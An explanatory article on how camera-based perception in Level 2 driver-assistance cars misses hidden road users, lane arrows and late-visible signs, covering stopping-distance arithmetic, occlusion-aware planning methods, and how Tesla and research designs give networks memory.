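# Hidden Road Users and Late-Appearing Signs: How Camera Perception in Driver-Assistance Cars Fails and How It Is Tested

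## How a driver-assistance car sees the road, and three ways it can miss what matters

A driver-assistance car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver constantly supervises it. Most such cars rely largely on camera images to find their lane, read signs and detect other road users. Neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on example images instead of writing rule by rule, turn those images into a description of the road. This description has gaps because the cameras can't see things like a cyclist behind a van or a painted arrow that the car has already driven over. Errors that start in these gaps differ from the better-known errors caused by fog and glare, and they require different tests.

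### What Level 2 means

SAE International, an engineering body whose terms are shared by regulators in Europe and the United States, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Driver assistance that combines steering with speed control is Level 2, which SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) labels "partial driving automation". The levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, controls the speed still has the driver's role, even while neglecting it. Likewise, a Level 2 car that goes for hours without a mistake stays at Level 2 as long as its design requires a supervising driver.

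Automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, falls outside the levels, because it steps in only for a moment.

According to the chart in SAE Update (2022), the driver of a Level 2 car must supervise constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Some systems allow hands-free driving, as SAE Update notes, but the driver must still supervise. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an approval rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), also leaves responsibility with the driver, even when the system starts a manoeuvre on its own. It requires the car to check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, warn a disengaged driver, and stop if the driver does not respond. The regulation notes that such monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the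 road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls, describes the driver's duty similarly. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it writes that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times". The system it is investigating, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is Level 2 by Tesla's own account, despite its name.

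### From camera images to a planned path

Tesla's design from around 2021 is a useful example because its main steps are common in the field. Eight cameras around the car each deliver about 36 images a second, 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high. A car approaching traffic lights at 50 km/h moves about 39 centimetres between images.

The first network converts each image separately into image features, which are arrays of numbers that respond to edges and textures at a fine scale and to whole objects at a coarse scale. It then combines the scales so that the wider scene can help identify small details. For example, a small dark patch could be a distant car or a stain on the asphalt, and its position near the road's vanishing point helps the network tell which.

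These features are located in flat images, but a car needs distances. One could detect the kerb in each image and then project it onto the ground, but small errors in the image become large errors in distance. On a flat road, a point at distance Z appears y = fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height and f is its focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.4 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a kerb 50 metres away appears 28 pixels below the horizon. If it is detected one pixel too high, the estimated distance rises to nearly 52 metres. At 100 metres, the same error adds almost 8 metres, and a change in the car's pitch of about a twentieth of a degree is enough to cause it.

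Engineers therefore train the network to fill in a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above, directly from all the cameras together, often using a mechanism called attention. For each cell of the grid, the network computes a query q, a list of numbers encoding the cell's position. For each patch i of each image, it computes a key kᵢ, which encodes the patch's location and what it shows, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content to pass on. The cell receives the weighted sum Σ wᵢvᵢ, with each weight wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ). The weights depend on what is in the picture as well as on where the cameras point, so if the patch that would normally supply a cell shows only the side of a van, the cell can draw on another patch or another camera.

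The grid also has cells for ground that no camera can currently see. The network infers their contents from the surroundings and its training. This usually works well for kerbs, because a kerb that disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side probably runs straight in between. The inference is almost useless for cyclists, since the side of a van looks the same whether or not somebody is riding behind it.

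Separate output stages use the shared grid to compute the positions of vehicles and pedestrians, the lanes, the signs and the state of the traffic signals. A planner works from these outputs. Tesla's planner at the time compared thousands of candidate manoeuvres and then smoothed the best one into a path covering the next 10 to 15 seconds, trading off clearance, comfort and progress.

Newer designs separate these steps less clearly. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's driving software, described a single network that turns sensor input into control commands and is trained as a whole. He contrasted it with the modular systems of other companies. Such a network need not contain an explicit list of cyclists and signs, but it still works from the same images, so it also lacks any information missing from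 them.

### Three failures at one intersection

Suppose the road to the traffic lights has two lanes, the left for turning only and the right for going straight on. Arrows painted on the asphalt about 40 metres before the stop line mark the lanes. Beyond the junction, the speed limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h. The car can go wrong here in three largely unrelated ways that lead to the same result.

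**The road user has not yet been visible.** A van turns across the junction while a cyclist on its far side rides toward the car's lane. None of the car's cameras can see the cyclist until the van clears. Better training or a longer memory would not help, because the cameras have not yet captured anything of the cyclist. The car needs a camera or another sensor in a better position, or it has to slow down because someone might be behind the van. The supervising driver is not much help either, because they look out from almost the same place as the windscreen cameras. UNECE's regulation includes a mild form of this problem in its crossing-bicycle test, where the dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h and must be out of sight while it gets up to speed.

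**The marking was visible earlier but was not retained.** A car drives over the arrow in its lane, then waits for a minute behind other traffic at a red light. A network that processes each image separately keeps no record of the arrow. A network that stores the last few seconds also loses it, because after a minute it holds only images of the vehicle ahead. When the light changes, the software has to work out which directions the lane allows from a map, the movement of other cars, or a memory organized by place on the road instead of by time. Engineers have tried this kind of memory, among others. Human drivers have an advantage here because most people can remember an arrow for a minute.

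The cyclist can also fall into this category if she was in plain view before the van passed in front of her. The system then had evidence of her, and it fails if it doesn't keep estimating where she is while she is hidden, a task researchers call object permanence. In a crash report, this case could look exactly like one in which she was hidden from the start.

**The sign is visible, but the system recognises it too late.** A parked lorry may hide a new speed-limit sign on the right-hand verge until the car is 20 metres away. At 50 km/h, that leaves the software 1.4 seconds, or about 50 images, to find the sign, read the number at a steepening angle and work out which road or lane it applies to. A "30" beside a junction may apply to a side road or an exit lane. Under UNECE's regulation, the system "shall aim to" determine the limit for the car's current lane, wording the regulation uses for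 requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If the new limit is lower than the system's target speed, the system must lower that speed automatically. If it reads the sign late, the car therefore speeds for a few seconds. If it misses the sign, the car can speed for several kilometres. If it reads the sign correctly but assigns the limit to the wrong lane, the car may brake for no reason in front of other traffic.

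Lane arrows hidden under queueing cars belong with these failures, although discussions of hidden objects mostly concern pedestrians and cyclists. The same arrow can produce any of the three errors, depending on when the car arrives. If the car joins the end of a long queue, the arrow may never have been in view. If it came early and has since rolled past the arrow, the arrow was in view and is gone. If the queue moves off and uncovers the arrow a car's length ahead, the arrow becomes readable when a lane change is already awkward. Each error can leave the car in the wrong lane. NHTSA has collected reports of Teslas using FSD that went straight on from turn-only lanes, but its summary does not establish whether those cars missed the arrow, misread it, or detected it and drove on anyway.

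### Clear images, spoiled images and bad plans

Occlusion occurs when one object blocks the line of sight to another, while degraded visibility occurs when glare, fog, dust or dirt spoils the whole image. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the car cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

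The practical difference is whether the car can detect the problem. Fog lowers contrast across the whole picture, and dirt on a lens stays put while the scene moves, so software can look for both and hand control to the driver. UNECE's regulation requires systems to detect and respond to sensor blockage that affects safe operation. When a van hides a cyclist, the image is still sharp and well lit, and every visible object may be correctly labelled, so the software has no fault to report.

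Researchers also classify the two problems separately. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, puts weather, lighting and partial sensor failure under "multi-sensor robustness", and hidden road users and object permanence under "temporal understanding". The categories can overlap on a real road. Spray from a lorry degrades the image while the lorry blocks the view, and a smear on part of the lens blocks the view much as an obstacle would.

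Perception errors also need to be distinguished from planning errors. In a perception error, the system's description of the road is wrong or incomplete, whereas in a planning error the description is right but the car responds wrongly. For example, the software may register a turn-only arrow but still follow the navigation route straight on. A bystander can't tell which kind of error has happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) separately covers whether FSD accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds to them appropriately. To distinguish the two, an investigator needs the car's internal data as well as video of what it did. This is harder when a single network runs from sensors to controls, because there may be no intermediate description of the road to inspect. According to Elluswamy, Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable.

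Slowing down for a van that might hide someone involves both perception and planning. The perception part can at best report that a patch of ground is out of view, and the planning part sets the speed.

### The cut-out, and what other sensors add

In a cut-out, a common test scenario, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slow or stopped vehicle that it was hiding. The driver-assistance car has been following the vehicle that blocked its view, so when that vehicle pulls aside, the lane briefly looks free. If the car's set speed is higher than its current speed, the system may accelerate just as the hidden vehicle comes into view.

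UNECE's regulation defines the basic cut-out test for motorways. The car under test travels at 70 km/h and the lead car at 50. The lead car starts to change lanes, without indicating, when it is three seconds, or about 42 metres, from a stationary vehicle. Further runs must include later cut-outs and other speeds. The manufacturer declares in advance the highest speed at which its system can cope without the driver.

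How well a car can respond to a hidden vehicle depends partly on its sensors, which vary between carmakers. Cars read signs and arrows almost entirely with cameras, because the meaning is in the print and paint. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed directly, even through fog and dust. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses and captures shape in much finer detail. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres when parking. None of these sensors can detect anything through the body of a van, but radar waves can pass underneath the vehicle in front and reflect off the one beyond it, which helps directly in a cut-out.

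Most makers combine cameras with radar, and some add lidar. Tesla instead moved toward using only cameras. Its 2014 cars had one forward camera, a radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors; from 2016 they had eight cameras as well as the radar. In May 2021 the company began to leave the radar out of new cars, and in 2022 it announced that it would drop the ultrasonic sensors too. According to NHTSA, FSD now relies exclusively on cameras to detect the road ahead and project a path. Without radar, the cars lose the echo from under the vehicle in front. Reading signs and remembering arrows always relied on cameras, so the change doesn't affect them.

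Evidence on how often these failures happen and what reduces them comes from theory, recorded driving data, simulation, test tracks and public roads. Crash investigations and automakers' testing add cases from cars in use, but outsiders can see only part of those records.

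## What sight lines and stopping distances allow

Some collisions are unavoidable by the time the hazard is visible to the camera. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van when a moving car is too close to stop, the car will hit her even if its network recognises her in the first image that shows her. The distance the car needs to stop depends on its speed, its brakes and its delay in responding. A similar calculation gives the distance at which a camera can first read a sign.

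### How fast a car can go and still stop

Let v be the car's speed and T the time from first sight of the pedestrian to the collision if the car doesn't brake. The car then has a distance vT in which to stop. It covers vt during its response delay t, while the software detects the pedestrian and the brakes build up pressure, and another v²/2a while braking at a constant deceleration a. It stops in time only if vt + v²/2a ≤ vT, which simplifies to

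v ≤ 2a(T − t).

If a car has one second of warning (T = 1 s), a half-second delay (t = 0.5 s) and hard braking on dry asphalt (a = 8 m/s²), the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car has 13.9 metres to stop in and travels half that distance before the brakes act, so it hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

Better perception can help only by shortening the delay t. Each tenth of a second cut from it raises the limit by nearly 6 km/h, but with no delay the limit would still be only 58 km/h, and above that speed no perception system could prevent this collision. At 50 km/h the car would have to be braking fully within 0.13 seconds, which is time for fewer than five camera images. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the limit with a half-second delay drops to 18 km/h. A supervising driver who needs a full second to reach the brake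 can't help, because T − t is then zero.

When someone steps out from behind a parked van, T is roughly the gap between the van and the car's path, divided by her walking speed. At 2 m/s, she crosses a one-metre gap in half a second. With a half-second delay, the limit is zero, because at any speed there is a stretch of road from which the car can neither stop short of her nor get past before she arrives. At walking pace, that stretch is only centimetres long and the impact is slight. Passing the van half a metre further out gives the car another quarter of a second and raises the limit by 14 km/h. A better camera would have to cut the delay in half to gain as much at that spot.

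When the obstacle is stationary, such as the stopped vehicle in a cut-out, the sight line determines the distance available for braking rather than the time. Under the same assumptions, a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 62 metres from 100 km/h.

### How far away a camera can read a sign

Suppose a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers a 50° field of view. Its focal length is then 640/tan 25°, or about 1,370 pixels, and a sign 0.6 metres across spans 0.6 × 1,370/Z pixels at a distance of Z metres. If the network can read the number only when the sign spans at least 20 pixels, it can first do so from about 41 metres away. At 90 km/h, the car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. But a sign 4 metres to one side leaves the camera's view when it is still nearly 9 metres ahead, so the network has about 1.3 seconds to read it, or 47 images at the frame rate of Tesla's 2021 cameras.

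That is plenty of time to read the number, but not enough to slow down comfortably before the sign. If the limit drops from 90 to 50 km/h, slowing down at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 108 metres. A car that starts braking 41 metres before the sign therefore passes it at about 77 km/h and reaches 50 km/h some 67 metres beyond it. To reach 50 km/h by the sign, it would have to brake at more than 5 m/s², which could easily surprise the driver behind.

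The field of view, the sign's size and the 20-pixel threshold are all assumptions, and the threshold is the least certain. A well-trained network may recognise the sign from fewer pixels, while motion blur or an awkward angle may mean it needs more. Unlike the limit for the pedestrian, this one depends on the camera, so engineers can change it. Doubling the focal length or the number of pixels across the same view doubles the reading distance to 82 metres, and a map that lists the speed limit removes the need to read the sign in time. A sharper camera does not help if a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away.

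### Planning for someone who might be there

If a car can't respond fast enough after a pedestrian appears, it has to slow down beforehand. Most of the theory on how to do this comes from work on fully automated cars, but the geometry is the same when a driver supervises. The usual objection is that a car that slows for everyone who might be there will hardly move.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a method that accounts for every hidden road user who obeys a stated set of rules. The software first draws a boundary around the area where it is certain to detect every road user. Wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses that boundary, it places an imagined road user, called a phantom. A phantom car may travel at any speed from zero to 1.2 times the speed limit, and a phantom pedestrian may walk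 in any direction at up to 2 m/s.

The software then computes everywhere each phantom could be at each moment in the next few seconds. By default it assumes that vehicles can accelerate or brake at up to 8.0 m/s², cyclists at up to 3.5 and pedestrians at up to 1.0. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a phantom car could be anywhere from the boundary to 17 metres inside the visible area after one second, and up to 50 metres inside it after three. The car may follow a planned path only if the path stays clear of all these regions and, as a rule, ends with the car at a standstill. The software repeats the calculation many times a second, so the car can keep driving as long as it keeps finding new plans that pass this test. If it finds none, it follows the last safe plan and stops.

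Traffic rules keep the regions from filling the whole road. For example, an oncoming phantom may not turn across the car's path when the car has priority, and vehicles merging in front of the car must leave a safe distance. The method calculates that distance with a reaction delay of 1.0 second for the car. The software also drops phantoms that could never cross the car's route or that are queuing behind another phantom. In one example, at a Munich intersection where two cars and a cyclist block the view, the software ends up with three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

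Koschi and Althoff claim that the resulting driving is not overly cautious, but their road test is weak evidence for that. They ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and a planner found safe paths in all but a few situations. However, the software assumed an unobstructed rectangular view of 100 by 60 metres. It therefore placed the phantoms at the edge of sensor range and not behind parked vans, where they would have slowed the car most. The planning was also done later on a computer, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving on that route. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), an earlier version of the approach, deals with blocked views, but only at three intersections.

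The drives also showed that the assumptions are not a true worst case. Detected pedestrians exceeded the assumed speed limit of 2 m/s in about 6 per cent of cases. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these to measurement errors or gaps in the road data. The software can raise the limit for a pedestrian it has detected, but not for one it hasn't. The guarantee also assumes that the car detects everyone in the visible area. If a camera network overlooks a cyclist in plain view, the method does not add a phantom to represent her.

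One way to make the car less timid is to use what it saw earlier. Suppose a car has watched both ends of a 15-metre blind stretch for three seconds. No vehicle can have been travelling through it at a steady 50 km/h all that time, because it would have covered 42 metres and come out. A method that uses only the current view still has to allow for such a vehicle. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes software that tracks where hidden road users could be and how fast they could be moving, and narrows those possibilities with each new view. The car can then drive more efficiently and keep its safety guarantee, which still depends on the same kind of assumptions about other road users. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies a stricter test, keeping a possible hidden vehicle only if some past movement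 fits the map, the vehicle's physical limits and everything the car saw in several earlier frames.

This helps most at junctions, where the car sees the side road from changing angles. It helps much less with the parked van, because a pedestrian could have been standing behind it the whole time.

Another approach is to accept some risk of collision. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, point out that a car required to avoid all risk may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. Their method lets the designer choose a tolerable probability of collision, ε. The software runs many random trials of what might emerge to estimate the probability of staying safe from the car's current position and speed. The car drives normally unless this estimate falls below 1 − ε, in which case the software limits the car's acceleration to raise the probability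 again. In simulation, this method was about as safe as braking for every possible risk, and quicker.

Choosing ε is difficult, and so is knowing whether the car meets it. Wang and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.1, which are fine for a demonstration but far too high for a street. Even at one in a thousand, a car that passed 50 parked vans a day and took the full permitted risk each time would hit someone about every three weeks. A realistic ε would have to be thousands of times smaller, and the software would need an estimate of how often people step out at that kind of place. *Don't double it* (2026) describes a way to learn such estimates from traffic data, using a network that predicts whether hidden areas contain cars, pedestrians or bicycles and how they will move. These estimates are likely to be least reliable for rare events, such as a child running out from between parked cars.

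### What a careful driver may assume

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) take a more legal approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines safe distances between road users and how each must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. Under the model, a car that follows the rules can still be in a collision but is not responsible for it.

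For hidden road users, the model starts from the "exposure time", the first moment when there is a clear line of sight between the car and the other road user. The ordinary rules apply from then on. Before then, the car must allow for a road user in any hidden position, moving at any possible speed, unless that would require someone to behave unreasonably.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need the exception because, if a car always assumed the worst case, it would wait for ever to join a main road hidden by a building. A vehicle behind the building could always be going fast enough to make joining unsafe. They therefore cap the assumed speed of hidden vehicles according to the road and who has priority. The car can then creep up to the junction slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle under the cap.

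In their second example, the cut-out, a car follows another on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at 10 m/s². Even with no response delay, it would have to stay 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, behind to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle hidden by the one in front. A half-second delay raises this to 60 metres. Drivers commonly keep less than 45 metres, so the model lets the car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment, the car may hit the stopped one, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may then be clearly responsible.

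They likewise let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not step into its path. This answers the objection that the car would be too timid, but it leaves out the event that a cautious driver slows down for. They prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, but the proof doesn't cover a four-year-old who doesn't know them. The car must brake once she is visible, but at 50 km/h with one second's warning it still hits her at 33 km/h.

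The model can be made more cautious by adjusting its limits on how fast hidden road users are assumed to move, and its designers want regulators to help set those limits. With a one-metre gap beside a parked van and the earlier assumptions about braking and delay, a hidden pedestrian who may move at up to 1 m/s limits the car to 29 km/h. At 2 m/s, the limit falls to zero. If the pedestrian is assumed to stay still, the car doesn't need to slow down. The formula can't determine which assumption is reasonable outside a school, so someone has to decide how much traffic delay to accept to protect a child who probably isn't there.

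### Watching what other drivers do

A car can also look for clues to what it can't see. If a driver in the next lane stops for no visible reason, there may be a pedestrian in front of that driver's car. *People as Sensors* (2017) made this a method by treating a visible driver's behaviour as a measurement of the space ahead of that driver. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to several drivers at once.

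Their network takes one second of a driver's movement, including position, speed and acceleration, and matches it to 100 learned patterns of what might lie ahead. Each pattern is a grid of one-metre cells covering 20 by 30 metres. Itkina (2022) explains in *Uncertainty-Aware Spatiotemporal Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* that a stopped vehicle suggests occupied space ahead and an accelerating one suggests free space. Constant speed is ambiguous because a driver moves steadily both on an empty road and in flowing traffic. The network therefore keeps several possible patterns and gives each a probability.

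The software then combines the drivers' grids using a rule that distinguishes missing information from conflicting information. It counts 95 per cent of each driver's estimate as evidence and treats the other 5 per cent as "don't know". If two drivers' estimates each give an 80 per cent probability that a cell is occupied, the combined figure is about 92 per cent. The rule assumes that the estimates are independent, which is wrong when two drivers are waiting at the same red light.

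Itkina and colleagues developed the method partly because planning for the worst case makes cars too cautious, but their results show that a less cautious method can miss more hidden vehicles. On recorded traffic from one intersection without signals, it classified 72.2 per cent of hidden cells correctly, against 68.2 per cent for the older method. But among hidden cells that were occupied, it classified only 66.0 per cent correctly, against 83.4 per cent for the older method. Most hidden cells are empty, so a method can improve its overall score by classifying more cells as free, even if it misses more vehicles. Itkina and colleagues say that the older method tended more to classify these areas as occupied.

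It would be safer to use such inferences only to slow down when other drivers stop, not to speed up when they accelerate. That would give up much of the benefit for traffic flow, and it works only if the other driver has seen the hazard. At the junction with the turning van, the van's driver might brake for the cyclist, which would warn the car, but there is no warning if the driver hasn't noticed her either. A parked van has no driver to watch, so the method can do little about a child stepping out from behind it, a situation that test tracks reproduce with dummies.

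### What memory can repair

Memory can rule out some hidden road users, but it can't lengthen the warning time for one the cameras have never captured.

On a first approach, memory can't make a sign readable much earlier, although combining several small, blurred images may gain a few metres. A stored map from earlier trips would help as long as the sign hasn't changed. But once the car has read the limit, it has to keep it in memory, because the car passes the sign within two seconds and the limit may apply for kilometres.

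Memory can help only when the car loses sight of something it has already seen, like a lane arrow that ends up beneath it or a cyclist who rides behind a van. Itkina and colleagues likewise distinguish their method from earlier ones that use memory to follow known objects through a temporary occlusion. The arrow and the cyclist need different kinds of memory. The arrow stays where it is, so its stored position remains useful for as long as the car can keep track of its own movement. The cyclist's position soon becomes uncertain. If she was riding at 15 km/h when she disappeared, then under Koschi and Althoff's limits on how hard cyclists can accelerate and brake, she could be anywhere from 2.5 to 15 metres further along her path after two seconds, and as far as 27 metres after three.

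## How a network is made to remember what it no longer sees

Engineers store some of the network's earlier results and feed them back in with the new images so that the network can keep track of an arrow the car has driven over or a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van. They have to decide what to store, how to correct it for the car's movement and when to delete it. Tesla described its choices in unusual detail at its AI Day presentation in 2021.

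### Tesla's two queues

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team at the time, explained that a network that uses input from a single moment can't determine whether a car is parked or moving, how fast it is going, or whether it is still there behind another vehicle. So his team added two stages after the bird's-eye-view grid. A feature queue stores the grid's features from earlier moments, along with the Tesla's own speed and acceleration. A video module then combines the stored entries with the current features, and the output stages use the result.

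New entries push out the oldest, so what the queue holds depends on when entries are added. One of Tesla's queues, a temporal memory, adds an entry at fixed time intervals. Karpathy's example was every 27 milliseconds, roughly the gap between images at 36 a second. If a passing vehicle briefly hides another car, the network can use entries from a moment earlier to keep reporting the hidden car.

The other queue adds an entry each time the car travels a fixed distance, so it acts as a spatial memory. Karpathy said only "a certain fixed distance", but *Tesla AI Day*, a blog summary of the presentation, gives one metre as an example.

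Tesla's patents support the time-based half of this account. *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera*, a patent available on Justia, covers the detection of vehicles and pedestrians. Tesla applied for it in 2022 and received it in November 2025. Its software picks 12, 14 or 16 sets of features spread over the previous three to nine seconds. Sixteen consecutive sets, 27 milliseconds apart, would cover less than half a second, so skipping most of the available sets extends the memory without adding computation.

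The patent describes no distance queue. It leaves lane markings and other static features to a separate bird's-eye-view network because they don't change from moment to moment. The abstract of the European Patent Office's *Vision-Based System Training with Simulated Content* (2024) covers static objects and describes software that combines bird's-eye-view features with those from earlier images. It gives no spacing, so the one-metre figure depends on the blog summary. Patents also list options that a company wants to protect, so Tesla's cars may use a different design.

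### One minute at a red light

At the intersection described earlier, the lane arrows are 40 metres before the stop line. Suppose the car drives over the arrow in its lane, stops 30 metres further on behind another car, and waits for a minute.

Suppose also that the time queue reaches back 15 seconds, the longest period the patent mentions. After 15 seconds of waiting, every entry shows the back of the car ahead. Between stopping and the light changing, the car captures more than 2,000 sets of nearly identical images. To keep the arrow, the queue would have to store all of them or sample so rarely that it missed fast-moving road users.

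A distance queue with one-metre spacing adds an entry for each metre the car travels, so it adds none while the car waits. It added 30 as the car drove from the arrow to the stopping point. If the bonnet hides the nearest four metres of road from the front camera, the last entry that shows the arrow is about 34 places back. A queue of 50 entries still holds that entry when the light changes, however long the car waited. The entry drops out after the car moves another 16 metres, when the car has already crossed the stop line.

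Tesla has not disclosed the length of its queue, but Karpathy said that markings seen 50 metres earlier help predict the road ahead. Remembering them would take about 50 entries at this spacing. In a traffic jam stretching 200 metres back from the lights, a 50-entry queue would lose the arrow unless the road authority had painted it again closer to the junction.

The distance queue records nothing while the car stands still, so it misses a cyclist who rides up and disappears behind a van during the wait. The time queue does record her, which is why Tesla used both.

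### A grid that stays with the road

Karpathy's team tried several kinds of video module, and he described one of them, a spatial recurrent network, at length. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next and revises it as new input arrives. Tesla laid out the hidden state as a two-dimensional grid over the road surface. The software uses the car's measured motion to locate the car on this grid and updates only the cells nearby and in view.

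Tesla did not publish the update rule. In a common form of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit, each cell follows

h(new) = (1 − z) · h(old) + z · c,

where h is the cell's stored content, c is the content that the current images suggest, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes. With a clear view of the asphalt, z should be close to 1. When a lorry covers the cell, z should be close to 0, so that the arrow stays in memory and the side of the lorry doesn't replace it. Karpathy described this kind of selective writing as one of the design's advantages.

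The gate has to close almost completely for this to work. If z stays at 0.1 while the lorry covers the cell and the network updates at every image, only 2 per cent of the original content is left after one second. Keeping half of it for a minute requires z to stay below about 0.0003. Not updating the covered cells avoids this loss.

In Karpathy's clips, the network that processed each moment separately lost track of two cars when a third passed in front of them, while the video network kept tracking both. When the cars were partly visible again, the single-moment network estimated their positions poorly. Tesla chose these clips and gave no error rates, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

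### What research designs store

Academic researchers were working on the same problem. In *Understanding Bird's-Eye View of Road Semantics using an Onboard Camera*, Can, Liniger and colleagues (2020) combined information over time to map the road from one camera's video. Saha, Mendez and colleagues (2021) did so to locate vehicles in *Enabling spatio-temporal aggregation in Birds-Eye-View Vehicle Estimation*. In a master's thesis, Fang (2022) explains that a network needs information from other times or viewpoints because an image is only a projection of the scene, with occlusions and distortions.

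Designs differ in whether they process the past all at once or step by step. *Improving Learned BEV Encoders with Combined Image and BEV Space Temporal Aggregation* (2024) calls these approaches parallel and recurrent. A parallel design processes the last k moments together, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to k, which limits how far back it can reach. A recurrent design takes in only the current images and its own previous result, so the computation per step stays constant, and in principle it can retain something indefinitely. The paper surveys existing designs and finds both approaches widespread and neither clearly better. Tesla's 2021 system combined them, with queues feeding a recurrent network.

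BEVFormer, a widely used research design from 2022, is recurrent and stores only the previous bird's-eye-view grid. Before reusing that grid, the software shifts and rotates it to match the car's movement, so that each cell covers the same patch of road as before. Each cell in the new grid then uses attention to draw on the old grid around its own position, because a moving car or cyclist will have left the cell it was in. BEVFormer has no rule for deleting old content, which fades as the network overwrites it or disappears when it passes the edge of the grid, about 50 metres from the car. The standard grid holds about 10 million numbers (200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers each), however long the car has been driving.

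Most of those cells describe empty asphalt. StreamPETR (2023) saves space by storing one record per detected object, with its features, position, velocity and time. In one configuration, it keeps the 256 highest-scoring candidates from each of the last four steps. These contain about 260,000 feature values, roughly a fortieth as many as BEVFormer's grid. The software converts each stored position to the car's current viewpoint and supplies the object's velocity and the time elapsed, so the network can account for the object's own movement.

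The network drops its oldest records after four steps, or two seconds on data sampled twice a second. An object stays in memory longer if the network keeps ranking it among the top candidates and so writes a new record for it. These records help with the cyclist behind the van, provided the network detected her before she disappeared, but they cover only objects and not the road surface.

Lane-map designs instead store the road layout as lines made up of points. StreamMapNet keeps the previous grid and its records of the lines detected with the highest confidence. It corrects both for the car's movement, merges the old grid with the new one through a gated update, and drops lines that score poorly. This takes only slightly more computing resources than BEVFormer's method because it uses stored data from only the previous step.

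MapTracker (2024) keeps a longer history of grids and line records and selects entries from roughly 1, 5, 10 and 15 metres back. Like Tesla's distance queue, it selects by distance because the latest few entries from a slow or stationary car all show much the same view. This takes more memory and computation, since the software has to store and align several grids. If the history holds a limited number of moments, a long wait can still push out the earlier views. Both designs concentrate on lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, so developers would have to add turn arrows as a separate category.

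Some newer designs use neither a grid nor a list of objects. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving*, compress the images from all cameras and several time steps into a small set of learned summaries, or tokens, which a larger network uses to drive. Their method has no built-in three-dimensional geometry, so the network has to learn how the car's movement changes the view. Compression makes a longer history practical, but the tokens keep information about an arrow only if the network has learned in training that arrows matter later.

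### How memory goes wrong

The stored position of a hidden cyclist can become wrong. If the software assumes that she keeps riding at 15 km/h while the van hides her, it places her about 8 metres further along after two seconds, but she may have braked hard and stopped after 2.5 metres. If the software keeps the wrong position, the car may brake for nobody or, worse, treat the place where she is standing as free.

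When a van hides a pedestrian, the software should track the range of her possible positions, as some planning methods do for road users who have never been visible. Deleting her after a fixed time doesn't work, because a passing van hides her for about a second and a parked one hides her for as long as it stays. Networks learn from their training examples when to delete a road user. If the people labelling those examples marked only visible road users, the network learns to delete the pedestrian as soon as the van covers her.

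For the arrow, the main danger is drift, an accumulating error in the car's estimate of its own movement. If the arrow is 40 metres behind the car, a 1 per cent error in the estimated distance travelled misplaces the arrow by 40 centimetres, which hardly matters. An error of one degree in the car's estimated heading shifts the arrow 70 centimetres sideways. An error of five degrees shifts it 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, so the car would store a correctly read arrow in the wrong lane. Five degrees is a large error for a short stretch of road, but the sideways shift grows with distance, so the stored positions of markings far behind the car are less reliable.

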